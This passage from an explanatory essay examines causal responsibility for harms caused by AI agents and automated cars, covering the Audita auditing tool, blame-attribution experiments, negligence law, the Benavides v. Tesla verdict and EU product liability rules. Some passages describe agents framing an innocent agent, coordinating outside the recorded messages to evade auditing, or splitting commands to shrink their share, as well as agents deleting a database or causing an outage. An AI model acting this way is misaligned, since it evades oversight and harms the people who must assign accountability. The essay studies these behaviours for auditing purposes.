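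The separate duty test also protects innocent agents from being framed. A malicious agent can follow the rule "send the harmful command if the planner's message arrives, and otherwise behave normally". The planner's innocent message is then a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated incidents of this and a related kind, Du and Chen's attackers raised an innocent agent's degree of responsibility to 1 every time. An auditing tool that measured only causation would have blamed that agent, but Audita never found it culpable.

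### How well does it work?

Du and Chen built their own benchmark, CulpaBench, from simulated accidents in a factory run by robots. They measured how far the degrees of responsibility each method assigned were from the correct ones. Audita's error was zero in all five main types of accident, while language-model judges that named a single culprit had average errors of 0.30 to 0.34. In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita assigned no responsibility to any agent, but the language-model judges always named a culprit, even though "none" was an available answer.

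The perfect score shows only that Audita applies its responsibility formula correctly. It doesn't show that the formula divides responsibility fairly, because Du and Chen used the same formula, in separate software, to calculate the correct degrees. A judge that can name only one culprit also cannot assign two agents half the responsibility each, even if it analyzes the accident accurately.

Du and Chen based the types of accident partly on 42 public records of real robot accidents. None involved overdetermination. Whenever several things went wrong, the accident would not have happened without every one of them, as with the PocketOS deletion. They included overdetermined accidents anyway because these are a hard case in legal and causal theory. If the records are typical, the cases on which theories of causation disagree are rare in practice, and most disputes will be about which but-for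 causes to include and whom to blame for them.

In a second test, teams of real language models worked on school maths problems, with some faults added deliberately. One agent, the aggregator, had a duty to combine three solvers' answers in a specified way. The average error was 0.59 for a language-model judge, 0.22 for Shapley values and 0.16 to 0.17 for Audita. Without its duty test, Audita's error rose to 0.41. The correct answers used to measure error also depended on the duties, so the test mainly favoured methods that took duties into account.

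Audita loses its advantage when it can't rerun the incident. On Who&When's fixed logs, a reduced version named the right agent in 41 percent of cases, compared with 41 to 51 percent for judges using the same language model.

### What Audita takes for granted

Whoever writes the list of duties strongly influences the result. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty and kept all the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 percent of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always be reported with the standard used to reach it. This improves on tools that rely on an annotator's unstated idea of correct behaviour, since a company that objects to its agent's duties can at least see what they are. The company should object before an accident, when nobody knows whom a given duty will hurt.

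Audita's rule for grouping messages prevents only some of the effects of splitting one party's conduct into several variables. If an agent sends several messages that have an effect only when all of them are present, Audita treats them as one variable. Du and Chen prove that this leaves every agent's degree unchanged, so an agent cannot lower its own by dividing one command into three parts. But the proof does not cover messages that are each enough to cause the failure, such as company B's two posts of the confidential file. Audita would count those posts separately, so B would still look less responsible than if it had posted the file once.

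Audita also assumes that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. Du and Chen tested this by moving 31 percent of the agents' coordination outside the record. Audita then missed 15.7 percent of the responsibility, though it never assigned too much to anyone in 1,200 simulated cases. Missing a cause is safer than accusing the wrong party, but it still benefits whoever acted outside the record.

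This could easily happen in the PocketOS case, where the agent found the token in a file rather than in a message from another agent. A record of messages might contain the deletion command and Railway's response, but it would not show who had put the token in the file. Audita could blame PocketOS for storing it there only if the company was a registered participant with a duty to keep such tokens away from agents.

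## How do juries, regulators and the public turn causes into blame?

Audita uses a list of registered duties to pick the culpable agents out of a longer list of causes. Juries, regulators and newspaper readers must choose in a similar way, usually without a written list of duties. The PocketOS model has four but-for causes, or five if the stored key is included, and hardly anyone blames them all equally. Psychologists call this step causal selection, and some have begun to study it in stories about AI.

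### Who robbed the bank?

Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with British and American participants, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In each story, money disappeared after bank accounts were hacked, in most versions by an AI system that had been talking to a user. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

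In the first experiment, with 50 participants, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose hacking by itself. Its average causal rating was 80, against 42 for Brown, and the ratings for blame were similar. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided:

| What the AI decided | AI's causal rating | Brown's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means, because Brown told it to hack the bank | 62 | 82 |
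| The means only | 80 | 51 |
| Both the goal and the means | 78 | 48 |

When Brown ordered the hack, participants rated the losses about equally unlikely without him (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22). They still rated him 20 points higher as a cause. So they treated both parties as making a difference to the outcome, much as the but-for test does, and then used some other criterion to rank them. Carro and Lagnado attribute the gap to autonomy, since an AI that follows orders seems only to pass on the user's decision.

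The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the bank. The AI got a causal rating of 56, compared with Brown's 82 for giving the same order. The person who obeyed got 84, compared with 62 for the AI that obeyed Brown. People may think that only a human can refuse an order. If so, the result could change as more people learn that AI models often do refuse harmful requests.

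The last two experiments changed the list of parties, so they come closest to testing how the choice of variables affects blame. One added the AI's developer, who had released the AI despite finding that it could attack banks in the version where Brown ordered the hack, and had skipped the safety tests in the version where the AI chose the hack. The developer's causal ratings were about 78 and 82 in the two versions. Adding the developer hardly affected the AI's ratings but lowered Brown's, especially in the version where the AI chose the hack, even though that version now mentioned that Brown had left the system unsupervised.

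The other experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the attack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the hack, dividing it halved Brown's causal rating to 25 and lowered his blame rating from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so adding a party did not force them to lower anyone's score. When Brown ordered the hack, the division made little difference.

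The tool also got a higher causal rating than the language model, 78 against 69. Crane reacted similarly to the PocketOS deletion, calling it a Cursor failure and a Railway failure but not an Anthropic one. If people generally react this way, a customer has a reason to describe a coding agent as Cursor plus Claude, and Anysphere has a reason to call it "the AI".

All five experiments used the same fictional crime, and the stories stated as fact what each party had done, which real news reports seldom can. The effect of describing the AI as two parts rather than one comes from comparing two separately recruited groups, whose average ages differed by almost eight years. Randomly assigning people to the two descriptions would give stronger evidence.

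### The professor's pen

The AI broke a rule by choosing to rob a bank, whereas Brown's vague request broke none. *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment* (2008), by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, shows how much that difference can matter when the actions are otherwise alike. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. A professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

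Eighteen students read about a professor who broke a rule by taking a pen and an assistant who was allowed to take one, which left no pens for anyone else. They rated whether each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The professor's average was 2.2 and the assistant's was −1.2, even though each was a but-for cause if one more pen would have been enough. Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering explains the difference by ranking a world where the professor obeys the rule as more normal than one where the assistant doesn't take a pen.

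Another explanation is that people decide whom to blame first and then adjust their causal judgment to fit. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, participants were more likely to name a speeding driver as the cause of a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. His motive did not affect how the crash happened. If people judge AI incidents the same way, they will see an unpopular company's software as more of a cause than the same software from a company they like.

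Kominsky and colleagues found in *Causal Superseding* (2015) that one person's violation of a rule also made another person seem less of a cause, but only when the outcome needed both of their actions. The Cost Explorer outage needed both Kiro's command and the broad permission. By stressing that somebody had misconfigured the permission, Amazon may therefore have also made Kiro's command seem less important.

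The evidence conflicts for cars that a person and a machine control together. *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. When only the human or only the machine made an error, participants blamed the one that erred more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warn that juries could therefore be too lenient with faulty software. But Carro and Lagnado cite two later studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than humans. Awad also worked on those, so the conflict isn't between rival research groups, and the details of the scenarios probably matter a good deal.

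### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish predicted the opposite of what Carro and Lagnado found in their first experiment. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame a human operator who had little control over it. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and whoever made it.

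One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, and the operators misread the plant's condition. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. In both cases, those who criticized the operators treated human error as a variable and the design that had encouraged it as background.

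The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits Elish's account. Prosecutors charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not Uber. Other cases do not fit. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the company responsible. No employee had been supervising the conversation, so there was no operator to blame. Brown, too, was only a customer with a vague request, which may be why participants blamed the AI more than him.

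Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Tesla's Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A driver can choose not to drink before driving, so this verdict is a poor example of a crumple zone. To show that a verdict is a crumple zone, a critic needs evidence that the operator could have done little to prevent the harm, or that the design caused the operator's mistake.

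### How lawyers shorten the list

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the harm. Lawyers therefore apply the but-for test only to the breach, asking whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. This rules out many odd causes, such as a company's decision to go into business.

It also settles part of the argument about the automated car that was doing 18 m/s where the limit was 15. If the alleged breach is exceeding the limit, the court compares 18 with 15, and on that comparison the speeding caused the severe injury but not the collision. A claimant who wants compensation for the collision has to allege a different breach, such as failing to slow the car to 10 m/s, as a careful operator would have done on that street. The claimant's lawyer therefore chooses which breach to allege,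 and the law then determines the alternative that the court compares with what happened.

Courts relax the but-for test when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), a fire started by a railway merged with another and burned the claimant's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. A judge could apply the same reasoning to two AI agents that delete a database at the same instant.

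The doctrine of proximate cause excludes remote causes by limiting liability to harms closely enough connected to the breach. In one influential version, the harm must result from a risk that made the conduct careless. Suppose a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing over the gun was a but-for cause of the broken toe, but the hunter would not be liable for it under this version, because the act was careless due to the risk that she might shoot somebody. A token that can delete volumes would easily pass this test in the PocketOS case, since unwanted deletion is the risk that makes such a token dangerous.

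The court may then have to divide fault among whoever remains. There is no test like "but for" to guide this step, and a jury usually just assigns each one a percentage.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road with Autopilot engaged. He had pressed the accelerator, which raised the speed to 62 mph and overrode the cruise control's limit of 45. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe,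 but the car did not warn McGee of them or apply its emergency brakes.

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon claimed that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on roads Tesla had not intended it for, did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention, and did not brake for obstacles outside the lane. They also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Set the braking claim aside for a moment. Let *D* = 1 if Autopilot has the other two alleged design faults, *M* = 1 if McGee takes his eyes off the road and *Y* = 1 if the car crashes. The two sides in effect proposed different equations:

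| | McGee's inattention | The crash | Result of setting *D* to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs | *M* = *D* | *Y* = *M* | No crash |
| Tesla | *M* = 1, whatever the design | *Y* = *M* | The same crash |

McGee's inattention is a but-for cause in both models. The plaintiffs wanted the jury to treat it as something a better design would have changed, while Tesla wanted the jury to treat it as given.

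In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the "sole" cause and that no car in existence in 2019 would have stopped. This argument holds McGee's conduct fixed and varies the car. It is a strong reply to the claim about braking, especially since Tesla's tests of top-rated 2019 cars found that none could have avoided the collision. But it doesn't answer the claim about attention, because holding *M* at 1 blocks the only route by which *D* could affect the crash.

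Tesla therefore also had to dispute the plaintiffs' equation for *M*. It called the idea that a camera would have made McGee watch the road "what-if supposition". Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and the parties agreed that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

The plaintiffs could point to McGee's testimony that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. He had also collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months of ownership. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. That record supports both sides, because it suggests that Tesla's controls were easy to get around and that McGee repeatedly got around them.

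Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to exclude the possibility that McGee would have reached for his phone anyway. They needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, even if it was not the only or main cause. Tesla described the danger it was supposed to warn about as driving while distracted, which it said everybody knows is dangerous. Bloom rejected that description because, in her view, the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and a jury could find that this danger was not obvious.

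Florida law restricts which alternative designs count. Under one of its two tests for a defect, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk and so must, in effect, name a contrast. A statute also ties the assessment to the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues on this basis that the missing features were not industry custom in 2019. But the statute refers to scientific and technical knowledge, and a feature can be technically possible without being common. Since 2017, General Motors had sold Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla's better point is that the plaintiffs' experts identified no 2019 car with all three features.

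In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. No formula for causal responsibility produces those percentages. If the plaintiffs' equations are right, the design and the inattention were both but-for causes, each with degree of responsibility 1. The jury presumably compared how badly McGee and Tesla had behaved.

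Because the jury assigned one percentage to each party, the plaintiffs could not raise Tesla's share just by splitting its conduct into more defects. They had sued McGee separately and settled with him, as Fortune (2025) reported, so he was not a defendant at the trial. Florida allows a defendant to reduce its share by proving that someone outside the case was also at fault, which gave Tesla a reason to have McGee included among the parties the jury could blame. Each percentage point assigned to him saved Tesla about $1.3 million in compensatory damages but did not reduce the punitive damages, which were for Tesla's own conduct. The jury assigned most of the fault to the nearest human, as Elish would expect, but this did not protect the manufacturer from a very large award.

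Tesla still maintains that even if it was partly at fault, McGee's share of the blame should have been much closer to 100 percent. In a decision made public in February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

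### One crash or many

Regulators can avoid some of the difficulty of judging McGee's attention because they don't have to decide what one driver would have done. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA investigated Autopilot. The agency was concerned that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. To support that finding, NHTSA needs evidence that weak controls make inattention more common. That claim concerns general causation, and it can be true even if McGee would have dropped his phone and looked for it in any car.

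An agency that investigates a single crash has a narrower task. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla that crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. McGee pressed the pedal no more than 20 percent and the car kept steering, so he had overridden only part of the system. In either case, the word "overrode" can mislead if readers take it to rule out the design as a cause. An investigator would still have to find out whether the system had influenced what the driver did.

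### The European presumptions

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for an injured person to go from evidence that a product can cause a type of harm to proof that it did so in their case. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Claimants must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

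A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. For complicated products, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if proving it would be excessively difficult even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

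The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, usually by proposing a more detailed causal model. Suppose an automated car recognises pedestrians one second late and hits a woman while travelling at 18 m/s. Such a collision is typical of that defect, so the court presumes that the defect caused her injuries. The manufacturer produces data showing that she stepped out only 20 metres ahead of the car. Even a car that reacted instantly and braked at 7 m/s² would have needed 23 metres to stop, so the defect did not cause the collision.

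However, the instant car would have hit her at √(18² − 14 × 20) ≈ 6.6 m/s, while the defective one hit her at √(18² − 14 × 2) ≈ 17.2 m/s. If injuries become severe above 8 m/s, as in the earlier example, the manufacturer has not rebutted the presumption that the defect caused her *severe* injury. The presumption means the pedestrian doesn't have to find the distance and do these calculations herself. She also loses nothing if the data are missing, and the manufacturer has a strong reason to keep the data.

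The directive also treats the fault of other people differently from Florida law:

| | Florida | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Must the claimant identify a better design? | Yes, under one of the two tests for a defect | No, the test is the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires |
| Who proves the causal link? | The claimant | The claimant, unless a presumption applies |
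| Does a third party's fault reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim? | Yes, by that party's share | No |

McGee was a third party, so under the directive his recklessness would not have reduced Tesla's liability to Angulo or Benavides Leon's family if they could prove a defect and a causal link. Tesla could have tried to recover part of the money from him afterwards. If McGee had been the injured person, a court could have reduced or refused his compensation because of his fault.

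None of this would help PocketOS, because the directive compensates only natural persons, not companies, and excludes destroyed data that were used for professional purposes. The company would have to rely on its contracts or on ordinary negligence law, where it would have to argue for its own list of causes.

Even with a presumption, the claimant has to say what was wrong with the product, and no rule lists the possible defects. A lawyer who never thinks of driver monitoring will not get a ruling on it. The directive does remove one risk in choosing variables. If one company's defective component makes another company's product dangerous, both manufacturers can be liable to the victim for the full amount. A consumer injured by an AI agent would therefore not need to work out how much of the failure came from the language model and how much from the software around it, though the two companies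 could dispute that between themselves later.
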